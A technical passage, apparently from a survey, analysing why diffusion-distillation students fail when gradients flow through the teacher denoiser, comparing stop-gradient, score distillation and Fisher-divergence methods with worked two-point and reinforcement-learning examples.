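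The score explains why the two updates disagree. Write $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance and $s(x)$ for the score. The relation between score and denoiser given earlier, rearranged, is

$$x - D(x) = -\sigma^2 s(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L(x) = \tfrac12\,\sigma^4\,\|s(x)\|^2 .$$

With stop-gradient, the gradient is $-\sigma^2 s(x)$, and descent moves the image along the score towards higher density. The full gradient is $\sigma^4 H(x)\,s(x)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density. Descent on it reduces the length of the score, which is zero at every flat point of the density, whether a peak, a saddle or the bottom of a valley. Full gradient descent can therefore converge to $x = 0$, a local minimum where the density of the noisy data is 0.208, compared with 0.288 at the peaks.

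So the student can exploit even a perfect teacher. The denoiser correctly returns 0 at 0, because the average is the best estimate when two originals are equally likely. The residual is therefore zero, although 0 is not one of the originals. The student doesn't need an unusual input either, since at this noise level about 19 per cent of ordinary noisy data lies within 0.4407 of the midpoint. The equivalent for photographs is a double exposure, two pictures averaged together. If all other pictures are much further away, the ideal denoiser returns the double exposure unchanged.

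In this example, the two updates differ most at intermediate noise levels, where the density has separate peaks and the valley between them is still wide. Above a noise variance of 1, the peaks merge into one at 0, and the stop-gradient update also leads there. At low noise the trap is narrow, reaching only 0.03 at $t = 0.1$, compared with about 0.33 in the earlier version with variance 0.25.

### With the time derivative restored

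In the full loss, the starting condition and the time derivative tie each image to the rest of its trajectory. The student therefore cannot stay at 0, but it can still get there while adding little to the loss.

This example keeps the two-point data and uses the ideal denoiser at every noise level, $D(x,t) = \tanh(x/t^2)$. One true trajectory passes through $x = 0.1$ when the noise variance is 0.5, at $t \approx 0.71$, and goes on to $+1$. A student could follow this trajectory exactly down to that point and then return $x = 0.1\,(t/0.71)^3$, which shrinks to 0. The residual, $x - t\,\frac{dx}{dt} - D(x,t)$, is zero until the student leaves the true trajectory, where it jumps to $-0.40$. It then fades, reaching about $-0.03$ at $t = 0.1$. The squared residual, averaged evenly over the logarithm of the noise level from 80 to 0.002, is about 0.0044, but the student's output is 0 when it should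 be $+1$.

About 4 per cent of noise patterns have trajectories that pass within 0.1 of the midpoint at that noise level. A student that sends all of these to 0 and gets everything else right has an average squared residual of about 0.00006. Its squared Wasserstein distance from the data is 0.04, roughly 700 times as large. A small loss can therefore accompany a much larger error, so the exponential bounds are not just a product of cautious proofs.

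A trained network might well do something like this. The true map from starting noise to final image jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ as the noise crosses zero, and a smooth network has to output the values in between. Boffi and colleagues had the same problem when they trained small networks to turn a two-dimensional Gaussian into a checkerboard. The main errors were at the edges of the squares, where the ideal map is discontinuous.

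It is one thing for cheap wrong solutions to exist and another for training to find them. Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, tested this with physics-informed networks. One of their test equations is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y\,(1 - y^2),$$

which has the same structure as the two-point example at a fixed noise level. Solutions that start above 0 rise to $+1$, those that start below fall to $-1$, and 0 is an unstable fixed point. A solution can stay there forever, but the slightest disturbance sends it away. The constant solution $y = 0$ satisfies the equation perfectly and fails only to match the starting value. Rohrhofer and colleagues built the starting value into the network. To reach 0, the network had to violate the equation for a while and could then satisfy it for the rest of the time interval.

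Many of the networks learned a wrong solution. All the wrong solutions in this system approached 0, and they were more common when the starting value was near 0 or the time interval was long. To check that the networks were large enough to represent the true solution, Rohrhofer and colleagues trained a second group with ten points from it for the first 25,000 epochs. This group then trained on the equation alone for another 25,000 epochs and kept the correct solution. For starting values close to 0, the networks with the wrong solution ended with a lower residual loss than the guided networks with the right one.

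Their simulation of fluid flowing past a round obstacle had a similar outcome. The true flow sheds vortices periodically. A network given data from only half of the first period settled into a steady flow without vortices, at a minimum loss of $8.28\times10^{-5}$. A control network given data throughout reproduced the vortices but had a higher minimum loss, $2.07\times10^{-4}$.

In these experiments the right-hand side of the equation is a known formula, so the failures cannot come from a teacher's blind spots or an unreliable Jacobian. Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, tested the role of the unstable fixed points. They added a penalty that is large when a network's solution has stopped changing at a place where the equation is locally unstable, and they phased it out halfway through training. For the equation above, they tried 25 combinations of starting value and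 time interval, with ten networks for each. Every network succeeded with the penalty, whereas no combination had a success rate above 10 per cent without it. Across the four systems they studied, every failed run without the penalty had converged to an unstable fixed point.

This is strong evidence that a residual loss can attract training to wrong but self-consistent solutions. It is less clear how far this applies to image distillation. Rohrhofer and colleagues point out that fixed points occur mainly in equations that do not depend explicitly on time, and a diffusion teacher's equation does. In the two-point example, 0 remains a fixed point at every noise level only because the data are symmetric. A double exposure of two real photographs might be nearly stationary at some noise levels but not others. Neither study tried stop-gradient, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the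 failures.

### Imperfect teachers

A real denoiser has errors of its own for a student to find. Adversarial examples against classifiers show how effective such a search can be, and simple arithmetic explains much of it. Suppose one output of a network depends on the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image through weights of average size 0.1. Change each number by 0.01, which is 0.5 per cent of the range from $-1$ to $1$, and choose each sign to match the sign of the weight. The changes all add up, and the output shifts by

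$$3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 3.1 .$$

If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and a typical shift would be about 0.06. An aligned change of the same size has more than 50 times the effect, though neither change would be visible. Random noise almost never produces the aligned pattern, but it can be computed with one backward pass through the network.

An ideal denoiser would be safe from invisible patterns of this sort, because its input Jacobian has a specific meaning. Manor and Michaeli (2023), in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, state the relation as the first step of a theorem that recovers all the moments of the posterior, the distribution of clean images that could lie behind a given noisy one:

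$$J_D(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x)}{\sigma^2} .$$

The numerator is the posterior covariance, which describes how the possible clean images differ. In the two-point example at $x = 0$, the clean value is equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$, so its variance is 1. Dividing by 0.5 gives 2, which is the slope of $\tanh(2x)$ at that point.

An ideal denoiser therefore responds only to changes in directions where the clean image is uncertain. Manor and Michaeli computed the main directions of this uncertainty for a face denoiser and found that they included the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips and how far the mouth was open. If no plausible photograph contains some faint pattern of pixels, the posterior variance along that pattern is close to zero, and an ideal denoiser barely responds to it.

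The formula also shows when the gradient through the teacher outweighs the direct gradient. In the loss without a time derivative, the full gradient is $(I - J_D)\,r$, where $r$ is the mismatch. Along a direction where the posterior variance exceeds the noise variance, $J_D$ is greater than 1 and the update reverses. This does not happen on average for ordinary noisy photographs, because the noisy image is itself an estimate of the clean one, with error variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the ideal denoiser's average error can't be larger. But it does happen for particular images that could have come from several quite different originals, and the full gradient can move a student to them and keep it there.

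Trained denoisers follow the formula only approximately. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, note that learned Jacobians, unlike covariances, are not perfectly symmetric and may have negative eigenvalues. They compared three image generators trained on ImageNet: the small SiT-S, the larger SiT-XL, and a version of SiT-XL with an extra training term. All three removed noise from the same 100 validation images at 19 noise levels. Their denoising errors did not separate the models, but the models that generated better images had Jacobians with larger top eigenvalues.

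Two teachers with similar denoising errors can therefore give a student quite different gradients. The ranking also suggests that a better generator might be easier to exploit as a teacher, because larger eigenvalues mean a stronger teacher path, at least along the directions where the teacher's prediction is uncertain. Nobody appears to have tested this on a student.

Meidler and colleagues compared the outputs and Jacobians of two large text-to-image models: SDXL-Base, which generates an image in 20 steps, and SDXL-Lightning, a four-step model that other researchers had distilled from it. Across 100 prompts with the same starting noise, the relative difference between the outputs was 0.75. The relative difference between the Jacobians was 25.09, or 3.27 after they removed 16 outlying prompts. Two example prompts had similar output differences, 0.67 for a photograph and 0.92 for a cartoon,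 but their Jacobian differences were 1.03 and 182.5.

These Jacobians describe how the final image responds to the text prompt, not how a denoiser responds to a noisy image. The outputs also differed considerably, so this isn't an example of nearly identical functions with different slopes. The result still shows that agreement between outputs does not imply agreement between Jacobians. Meidler and colleagues add that no widely used diffusion distillation method penalises differences between Jacobians.

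### Telling the explanations apart

There are three possible explanations for why images get worse when gradients flow through a teacher. The student may find adversarial directions, where the teacher makes errors that reduce the residual. It may settle at a spurious stationary point, where the teacher's answer is correct but the image is poor. Or the teacher's Jacobian may be so unreliable on inputs far from the training data that the gradient is not useful for improving the image.

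Automatic differentiation computes the exact derivative of the loss whatever the teacher's quality, so a small enough step against the gradient will lower the loss even if the teacher's Jacobian is completely wrong as a description of photographs. But that step may have to be very small. The slope of $x + 0.01\sin(x/0.0001)$, for example, changes sign about every 0.0003, so the gradient is not a reliable guide for steps longer than that. With longer steps, the loss would stay high or jump around, which is instability rather than exploitation.

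| Observation | Adversarial directions | Spurious stationary points | Unreliable Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training residual | Falls | Falls | Stays high or fluctuates |
| Residual of the same images under a separately trained teacher | Noticeably higher | Also low | High under both teachers |
| Same training with an exact denoiser | Distortion disappears | Distortion remains | Improves, except where slopes are steep |
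| Much smaller learning rate | Distortion remains | Distortion remains | Training improves |

The training residual is the easiest of these to record. If it is no lower than in a matching run with stop-gradient, exploitation is unlikely to be the main cause. Physics Informed Distillation does not report these loss values, so its experiment cannot rule out any of the three causes.

A second teacher would help if the residual turned out to be low, though two networks trained on the same photographs can share blind spots. An exact denoiser avoids that problem. For a finite set of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is a weighted average,

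$$D(x,t) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|^2}{2t^2}\right).$$

One could distil this formula into a student with a few thousand small images, once with gradients through the formula and once without. The formula has no learned errors, so distorted images with a low residual could not result from an attack on a flawed network. Computing the largest eigenvalue of $J_D - I$ at the student's outputs would then show whether those outputs lie at unstable points, the condition that Babic and colleagues penalise. If adding their penalty to the loss repaired the images while gradients still passed through the teacher, spurious stationary points would be the likely cause.

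The method of Graikos and colleagues could isolate the role of the Jacobian in trained teachers. They change a denoiser's eigenvalues by training it on slightly perturbed inputs as well as the usual ones. If two teachers had equal denoising error but different eigenvalues, and their students were equally distorted, the Jacobian would matter less than the argument suggests.

The evidence for stationary points is the most direct so far, but it comes from small physics problems. The case for adversarial directions is based on how attacks affect classifiers and on one hypothesis about distorted images. The evidence for unreliable Jacobians comes from researchers who measured gradient directions in score distillation, which uses a different loss and adds fresh noise to the student's output before passing it to the teacher.

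## Score distillation without the teacher's Jacobian

Score distillation trains a generator using a frozen diffusion model's estimate of the noise added to the generator's images. It began in 3D graphics. Its inventors dropped the teacher's Jacobian from the gradient nearly two years before Tee and colleagues published their hypothesis about adversarial attacks.

### The factor that DreamFusion leaves out

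*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) generates 3D objects from text. Because there were too few 3D models to train on, it uses Imagen, a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model, as a frozen teacher. It represents the object as a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. A renderer turns the field into an image from a random camera angle, and gradient descent adjusts the field's parameters $\theta$. Here $\theta$ describes a single object, but later methods use much the same update to train a network that generates many images.

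Write $x$ for the rendered image. Each training step adds fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = x + t\epsilon$, and the teacher estimates the noise as $\hat\epsilon(x_t) = (x_t - D(x_t,t))/t$. Poole and colleagues first tried the loss that had trained the teacher, but with the teacher fixed and the image free to change:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\tfrac12\, w(t)\,\|\hat\epsilon(x_t) - \epsilon\|^2\right],$$

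where $w(t)$ is a weight for each noise level. The gradient of this loss has three factors besides the weight:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\,w(t)\,\underbrace{\Big(\frac{dx}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}}_{\text{generator Jacobian}}\ \underbrace{J_{\hat\epsilon}(x_t)^{\top}}_{\text{teacher Jacobian}}\ \underbrace{\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t) - \epsilon\big)}_{\text{noise residual}}\Big].$$

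This did not produce realistic images. It failed even when $\theta$ was simply the pixels of one image, so the 3D renderer was not to blame. Poole and colleagues then left out the teacher Jacobian and called the result Score Distillation Sampling, or SDS:

$$g_{\mathrm{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w(t)\Big(\frac{dx}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t) - \epsilon\big)\right].$$

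Their pseudocode does this by differentiating the inner product of $\mathrm{sg}(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)$ and $x$.

DreamFusion omits the teacher's Jacobian partly to save compute, since including it means backpropagating through the whole diffusion model. The Jacobian is also poorly conditioned at low noise levels. It approximates a scaled matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, and at these levels it shrinks the residual far more in some directions than in others.

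The covariance formula that Manor and Michaeli use shows how severe this problem can be. The teacher Jacobian is $(I - J_D)/t$. Suppose photographs near $x$ vary in one direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 and do not vary in another. For a Gaussian spread, $I - J_D$ equals $t^2/(0.25 + t^2)$ in the first direction and 1 in the second. The two values differ by a factor of 1.25 at $t = 1$, but by a factor of 2,501 at $t = 0.01$. So at low noise, the full gradient removes patterns that no photograph contains but barely changes properties that vary between photographs, such as shape and colour.

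Neither reason has to do with exploitation. Poole and colleagues report no loss values for the failed attempt, so we can't tell whether the loss was low while the images were bad. They note that Graikos and colleagues concurrently got the full loss to work with carefully chosen schedules of noise levels. In their own trials, Poole and colleagues found the loss brittle and the schedules hard to tune.

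### What the shortened gradient minimises

A semi-gradient need not be the gradient of any loss, but *DreamFusion* shows in an appendix that SDS is the gradient of a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution.

Here $q$ is the distribution of noised copies of the image, a Gaussian centred on $x$ with standard deviation $t$, and $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution of noisy images. Moving $x$ shifts the Gaussian without changing its shape, so the average of $\log q$ stays constant. The only term that depends on $x$ is $-\mathbb{E}[\log p_t(x + t\epsilon)]$, and its gradient is minus the average score. The score is $-\hat\epsilon/t$, so the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[\hat\epsilon(x_t)]/t$. Subtracting the noise $\epsilon$ from $\hat\epsilon$ does not change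 the expected gradient, because $\epsilon$ averages to zero, but it makes individual estimates less variable.

We can also identify the loss that Poole and colleagues abandoned. The score of the Gaussian $q$ at $x_t$ is $-\epsilon/t$, so

$$\|\hat\epsilon(x_t) - \epsilon\|^2 = t^2\,\|\nabla\log q(x_t) - \nabla\log p_t(x_t)\|^2 .$$

The average squared difference between two scores is the Fisher divergence. Leaving out the teacher Jacobian therefore replaces the gradient of a Fisher divergence with the gradient of a KL divergence between the same two distributions. This holds exactly only if the teacher's output is a true score, which it isn't, because learned Jacobians are slightly asymmetric.

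Minimising the two divergences can produce different images. For the two-point data with noise variance 0.5, the ideal denoiser is $\tanh(2x)$. Descent on the Fisher divergence, with the teacher Jacobian included, moves an image away from the midpoint and ends near a data point. Descent on the KL divergence ends at the midpoint. The denoiser's slope there, averaged over the noise, is 0.96, which is below 1, so the average clean estimate is always slightly closer to 0 than the image is. At a noise variance of 0.25, the average slope is 1.46, and descent on the KL divergence also moves the image away from the midpoint.

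This is the opposite of the earlier result, where the gradient through the teacher trapped the student at the midpoint. The only change is the added noise, which moves the input to one side of the midpoint or the other. The denoiser then usually returns something closer to $-1$ or $+1$, and neither matches an image at 0.

So the teacher Jacobian does no harm in this example, and the failure reported in *DreamFusion* must have a cause that the example lacks. The learned Jacobian may have been wrong, or poor conditioning may have slowed training in many dimensions. Or training may have minimised the loss properly and still failed because, as Poole and colleagues point out, the most probable image under a generative model is often far from a typical one.

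*Score Jacobian Chaining* (2022), written at about the same time, arrives at a similar method, but its derivation never involves the teacher's Jacobian. It treats the teacher's score as the gradient with respect to the image and applies the chain rule to get the gradient with respect to the 3D parameters.

### Matching whole distributions

SDS optimizes one object at a time, so nothing in it keeps different outputs apart. *ProlificDreamer* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead matches a distribution of 3D objects to the teacher, using a method called variational score distillation. The score of the noised renderings is then no longer just $-\epsilon/t$, so an auxiliary score network is trained on the current renderings to estimate it. The update uses the difference between the teacher's noise estimate and the auxiliary network's. If the distribution shrinks to a single object, the auxiliary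 estimate becomes $\epsilon$ and the method reduces to SDS.

Distribution Matching Distillation, or DMD, applies this idea to image generators. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, train a network $G_\theta$ that turns noise $z$ into an image in one step. Write $q_\theta$ for the distribution of its images and $p$ for the teacher's. The objective is

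$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q_\theta(G_\theta(z)) - \log p(G_\theta(z))\big].$$

Changing $\theta$ moves each image, and by the chain rule this contributes the difference between the two scores at that image. It also changes the function $\log q_\theta$ itself, but that contribution averages to zero because the total probability is always 1. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\Big(\frac{dG_\theta(z)}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(s_{\text{student}}(x) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big)\right], \qquad x = G_\theta(z).$$

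The gradient here has no teacher Jacobian, even without dropping any terms. The objective contains $\log p$, which only has to be differentiated once, and its derivative is the score, which the teacher's forward pass computes directly.

Yin and colleagues add noise to the student's images before evaluating either score. Without noise, the distributions of student images and real images may not overlap, and the teacher's score would be unreliable where real images have almost no probability. Both the student and the auxiliary score network start as copies of the teacher. The auxiliary network keeps training on the student's latest images, while the teacher stays fixed.

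Even so, the teacher's score is often unreliable at low noise, because the student's images can lie where the density of real images is close to zero. A student trained with a KL gradient can also miss part of the data. In an illustration with two clusters, the student covered only the nearer one until Yin and colleagues added a regression loss on stored pairs of noise and teacher output. The full method reached an FID of 2.62 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

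*One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (Xu, Nie and Vahdat, 2025) extends the result to $f$-divergences, a large family of objectives that average a convex function $f$ of the density ratio $r = p/q$. The paper proves that, if $f$ is smooth enough, the gradient of the divergence is the same score difference multiplied by the weight $h(r) = f''(r)\,r^2$. The weight is 1 for the KL divergence above and $r$ for the KL divergence with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The weight $r$ reduces the influence of images that are improbable under the teacher, which helps because the teacher's score tends to be least accurate there.

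The code for these methods still contains a stop-gradient, but it serves a different purpose than in Physics Informed Distillation, where the loss is a meaningful residual and stop-gradient removes part of its true gradient. Xu and colleagues' loss is the inner product of the noised image with $\mathrm{sg}(v)$, where $v$ is the weighted score difference. The value of this loss is not meaningful. The loss is written this way so that the software returns $v$ as the gradient with respect to the image, and removing the stop-gradient would add terms that do not belong to the KL gradient. *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) still obtains the score difference by treating a stop-gradient target as constant.

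### Why a Fisher loss is different

The Fisher divergence between the student and the teacher is

$$F(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|s_{\text{student}}(x_t) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)\|^2 .$$

When a loss contains scores, its gradient contains derivatives of scores. The derivative of the teacher's score with respect to $x_t$ is $(J_D - I)/t^2$, where $J_D$ is the teacher's input Jacobian. If that term is dropped, the update is no longer the gradient of the stated loss, so the method needs a justification that KL methods do not.

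Keeping the term and backpropagating through both score networks is still not enough, because the student's score at a fixed point also changes when the student's distribution changes. In practice the auxiliary network represents that score, and its parameters stay fixed during a student update, so ordinary backpropagation misses this change.

Backpropagation through both networks can miss the entire gradient of $F$. Suppose the noised student images follow a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $V$, and the teacher's follow one with mean 0 and the same variance. The student's score minus the teacher's is $m/V$ at every point. Moving an image does not change this difference, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero even when the student's mean is wrong. The true gradient with respect to $m$ is $m/V^2$, and all of it comes from the change in the student's score function. The KL gradient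 at each image is $m/V$, so gradient descent moves the images towards the teacher's mean.

Score Implicit Matching, a 2024 method, adds a term to recover the missing part of the gradient. Without such a term, a run that backpropagates through both networks could fail because the gradient is incomplete, even if the teacher's Jacobian is accurate.

### Stopping the gradient at the teacher's input

Adversarial Diffusion Distillation trains text-to-image generators that need one to four steps. Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, combine an adversarial loss, in which a discriminator learns to tell the student's images from real ones, with a distillation loss. Up to the scaling of the noised image, the distillation loss is

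$$L_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[c(t)\,\big\|x - D\big(\mathrm{sg}(x + t\epsilon),\,t\big)\big\|^2\right],$$

where $x$ is the student's image and $c(t)$ is a weight. Sauer and colleagues add the noise because a clean image would be outside the distribution on which the teacher was trained. They place the stop-gradient on the noised image, before it enters the teacher, so the student receives a gradient only through the first $x$.

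Since $x - D(x_t,t)$ equals $t(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)$, this apparent reconstruction loss gives exactly the SDS update with a suitable choice of $c(t)$, as an appendix to the paper shows. Without the stop-gradient, the same expression would become the diffusion loss that failed in *DreamFusion*. Sauer and colleagues did not report a run without it, so we cannot tell from their results how much the stop-gradient mattered.

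The paper's results show that stopping the gradient is not enough. The distillation loss alone gave an FID of 315.6 after 4,000 iterations, compared with 20.8 for the adversarial loss alone and 20.6 for the two together with the default weighting. The student in these tests started from pretrained weights. A student that started from random weights and trained with both losses scored 293.6, which the paper describes as collapse.

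### Instability with a 14-billion-parameter teacher

In *SGMD*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) distil Wan2.1-T2V-14B, a 14-billion-parameter text-to-video model, into a four-step generator. They started from a Fisher loss because they thought KL methods were suppressing motion. When they let gradients pass through the teacher to its input, they found training "extremely unstable".

They attribute this to the inputs. The noised videos come from a student that is still learning, so many of them lie outside the teacher's training distribution. The teacher's input gradients may be unreliable there, and backpropagation can then amplify the errors. Their remedy is a loss they call teacher stop-gradient Fisher:

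$$L = \tfrac12\,\big\|s_{\text{aux}}(x_t,t) - s_{\text{teacher}}(\mathrm{sg}[x_t],t)\big\|^2 = \tfrac12\,c(t)\,\big\|D_{\text{aux}}(x_t,t) - D_{\text{teacher}}(\mathrm{sg}[x_t],t)\big\|^2 .$$

The student still receives a gradient through the auxiliary network, and the calculation keeps that network's input Jacobian. This fits their explanation, since the auxiliary network trains on the student's own videos, so its inputs resemble its training data.

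The two expressions have the same value but different gradients. A score contains the term $-x_t/t^2$ (again ignoring the scaling of the image). In the score version, the stop-gradient freezes this term for the teacher but not for the auxiliary network. In the denoiser version, the term has already cancelled. In the Gaussian example, descent moves the student's images away from the teacher's mean with the score version and towards it with the denoiser version. Wu and colleagues' pseudocode uses the denoiser version.

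According to their Proposition 3.1, if both networks give the exact scores, the loss gives a descent direction consistent with that of the KL divergence. The paper contains no proof, but the covariance formula supports a weaker claim for the denoiser version. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two denoisers, which is proportional to the score difference in the KL gradient. The new loss multiplies $\Delta$ by the auxiliary denoiser's Jacobian, which in the ideal case is a covariance matrix divided by $t^2$. The inner product of the result with $\Delta$ can't be negative, so the two gradients never oppose each other for a single noised video, though they may point in quite different directions.

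In the results below, FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) is a counterpart of FID for video, measured here against the teacher's own videos. Motion is the average speed at which the picture content moves. The last two columns are scores from VBench, a standard test for video generators.

| Method | Auxiliary updates per iteration | FVD (lower is better) | Motion | Quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
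| Teacher, 50 steps | None | 0.0 | 9.41 | 86.67 | 84.44 |
| DMD2, a later version of DMD | 5 | 115.1 | 4.51 | 85.05 | 77.46 |
| Teacher stop-gradient Fisher | 5 | 126.7 | 8.18 | 82.98 | 71.50 |
| Score Implicit Matching with teacher stop-gradient | 1 | 193.0 | 3.27 | 82.68 | 73.21 |
| SGMD | 1 | 100.3 | 9.29 | 84.77 | 75.64 |

The stop-gradient Fisher loss preserved much more motion than DMD2 but had a worse FVD, lower quality and a poorer match to the prompts. Wu and colleagues say that the auxiliary network fell behind the student and that quality tended to decline after some training. Their full method, SGMD, adds a term that pulls the student's output towards the auxiliary network's prediction, so that one auxiliary update per iteration is enough. They estimate that an iteration takes 77.5 seconds, compared with 255 for the DMD2-style baseline.

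Every distilled model in the table used either the KL gradient or a stop-gradient on the teacher, and the paper shows no results or training curve for a run with the teacher's input gradients switched on. The researchers therefore observed the instability but did not measure it. They also did not test their explanation that unfamiliar inputs cause it. One could test this by enabling the teacher's gradients only at high noise levels, where the noise hides most of the difference between generated and real videos. If the explanation is right, training should then be much more stable.

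### Two gradients compared

The most direct measurement comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mean Flow Distillation*. Their teacher is a flow-matching model, which outputs a velocity that carries noise towards an image. The method mixes the student's image with fresh noise to get an intermediate state $X_s$. From there, a numerical solver follows the teacher's velocity over a time interval, and does the same for an auxiliary model that tracks the student. The loss is half the squared difference $\Delta$ between the two average velocities, and its gradient is

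$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{dX_s}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(J_{\text{aux}} - J_{\text{teacher}}\big)^{\!\top}\Delta\right],$$

where each $J$ is the Jacobian of an average velocity with respect to $X_s$. Zhao and colleagues replace the difference of Jacobians with the identity matrix, citing SDS as the precedent, and compute both average velocities without recording them for backpropagation.

They computed the gradient with respect to $X_s$ both ways over 10,000 training steps on SANA, a text-to-image model with 1.6 billion parameters. The two gradients usually differed little in length, but their cosine similarity varied widely. It is 1 for gradients in the same direction and $-1$ for opposite ones, and many values were low, with some below zero. A step along one gradient would often do little to reduce the other objective, and would sometimes increase it. Training with the full gradient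 failed to produce good images. With the simplified gradient, a four-step student scored 33.28 against DMD2's 36.13 on a version of FID that measures distance from the teacher's images, where lower is better.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backpropagation through the networks and the solver adds noise and distorts the direction. This test is harsher than the others because the solver takes many steps. With their step size of 0.03, an interval of length 0.5 takes about 17 steps, so the full gradient passes back through about 17 evaluations of the teacher and as many of the auxiliary model. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's Jacobian from the effects of the auxiliary model's Jacobian and the long chain of steps.

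Even with perfect networks, the full and simplified gradients would be expected to point in different directions. The difference of two Jacobians can stretch, shrink or reverse $\Delta$, and there is no reason for it to resemble the identity. In the Gaussian example, the two velocity Jacobians are equal, so they cancel and the full gradient vanishes, while the simplified one still points the right way. The full gradient also treats the auxiliary model as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of the student's changing distribution. A low cosine between the two updates therefore does not by itself show that the teacher's Jacobian is inaccurate. Checking that would require a teacher whose exact Jacobian is known.

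In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues removed the auxiliary model and instead used the straight-line velocity from the noise to the student's image, much as SDS uses the injected noise $\epsilon$. Within 500 iterations the images became blurry and meaningless. According to their analysis, this loss should make the student return the teacher's average image for every input, which is collapse in the strict sense. An auxiliary model therefore seems to matter a great deal when the student has to produce many different images. Sauer and colleagues' result with the distillation loss alone also suggests this.

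Exploitation would appear as a low loss together with distorted images, and neither of these 2026 papers reports that combination. Wu and colleagues report instability. Zhao and colleagues report gradients in conflicting directions and a failed run, but not that run's loss. Both results fit unreliable Jacobians better than they fit exploitation, but they also fit the incomplete gradient of a Fisher-type loss.

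A low loss would be hard to interpret here anyway. In *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, Li, Jones and colleagues (2026) distilled generators of handwritten digits with DMD and found that the distribution-matching loss rose before it fell. The auxiliary network starts as a copy of the teacher, so the two scores initially agree whatever the student produces, and the measured difference grows as the auxiliary network learns to model the student's images. To demonstrate exploitation in score distillation, one would have to freeze the student, train the auxiliary network on the student's distorted images until it models them accurately, and find that its score still matches the teacher's.

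## What stop-gradient does to the objective and its solutions

A semi-gradient need not be the gradient of any loss, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent do not apply. We have to determine separately which points training can stop at and whether it reaches them.

### Differentiating one occurrence of the model

Shen and colleagues carry the labelling of parameters over to the model as a whole, treated as a function $f$. Write the loss as $\mathcal{O}[f_1, f_2]$, with $f_1$ outside the stop-gradient and $f_2$ inside. The semi-gradient is the function $g[f]$ for which

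$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathcal{O}[f+\varepsilon h,\, f]\,\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \langle g[f],\, h\rangle$$

for every direction of change $h$, where the inner product averages over the training inputs. Training can stop only where $g$ is zero.

Suppose the target $T[f]$ depends on the model $f$, and the loss is $\frac12\mathbb{E}\|f-\mathrm{sg}(T[f])\|^2$. The semi-gradient is then $f - T[f]$, so a descent step of size one replaces $f$ with $T[f]$. Training therefore iterates $T$, and converges if that iteration does, even if the loss rises along the way.

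If an update is the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its component $i$ with respect to parameter $j$ must equal the derivative of component $j$ with respect to parameter $i$, because second derivatives agree in either order. If the two differ, no such function exists, and following the update can take the parameters around a loop. Shen and colleagues show that four stop-gradient losses for flow maps fail this test.

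### Three states and a moving target

The classic example comes from reinforcement learning. A process starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. It then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. The value of a state is the expected future reward, so the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

A model with one free number per state, $a$, $b$ and $c$, learns by the rule in the JAX example, with the next reward plus the next state's value as the target. The expected squared residual over one run is

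$$R = \tfrac12\big[(a-b)^2 + (b-1)^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[(a-c)^2 + c^2\big].$$

Setting all three derivatives to zero gives $a = 1/2$, $b = 3/4$ and $c = 1/4$. These values are wrong for B and C, yet $R$ is 1/8 there and 1/4 at the true values. The reason becomes clear when we rewrite the two terms that involve $a$:

$$\tfrac12(a-b)^2 + \tfrac12(a-c)^2 = \Big(a - \frac{b+c}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{(b-c)^2}{4}.$$

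The last term is the variance of the value that comes after A. It is not zero at the true values, because B and C differ in value. Descent on the full gradient reduces this variance by moving $b$ and $c$ towards each other, which makes the reward predictions less accurate.

With a stop-gradient around each target, $b$ is trained only on the reward at B and $c$ only on the reward at C. The update is zero only at the true values. It fails the symmetry test because the update for $a$ depends on $b$, but the update for $b$ does not depend on $a$. If training starts at the minimum of $R$ and follows the semi-gradient, $R$ doubles while $b$ and $c$ become correct, so a loss with a stop-gradient can rise while the estimates improve.

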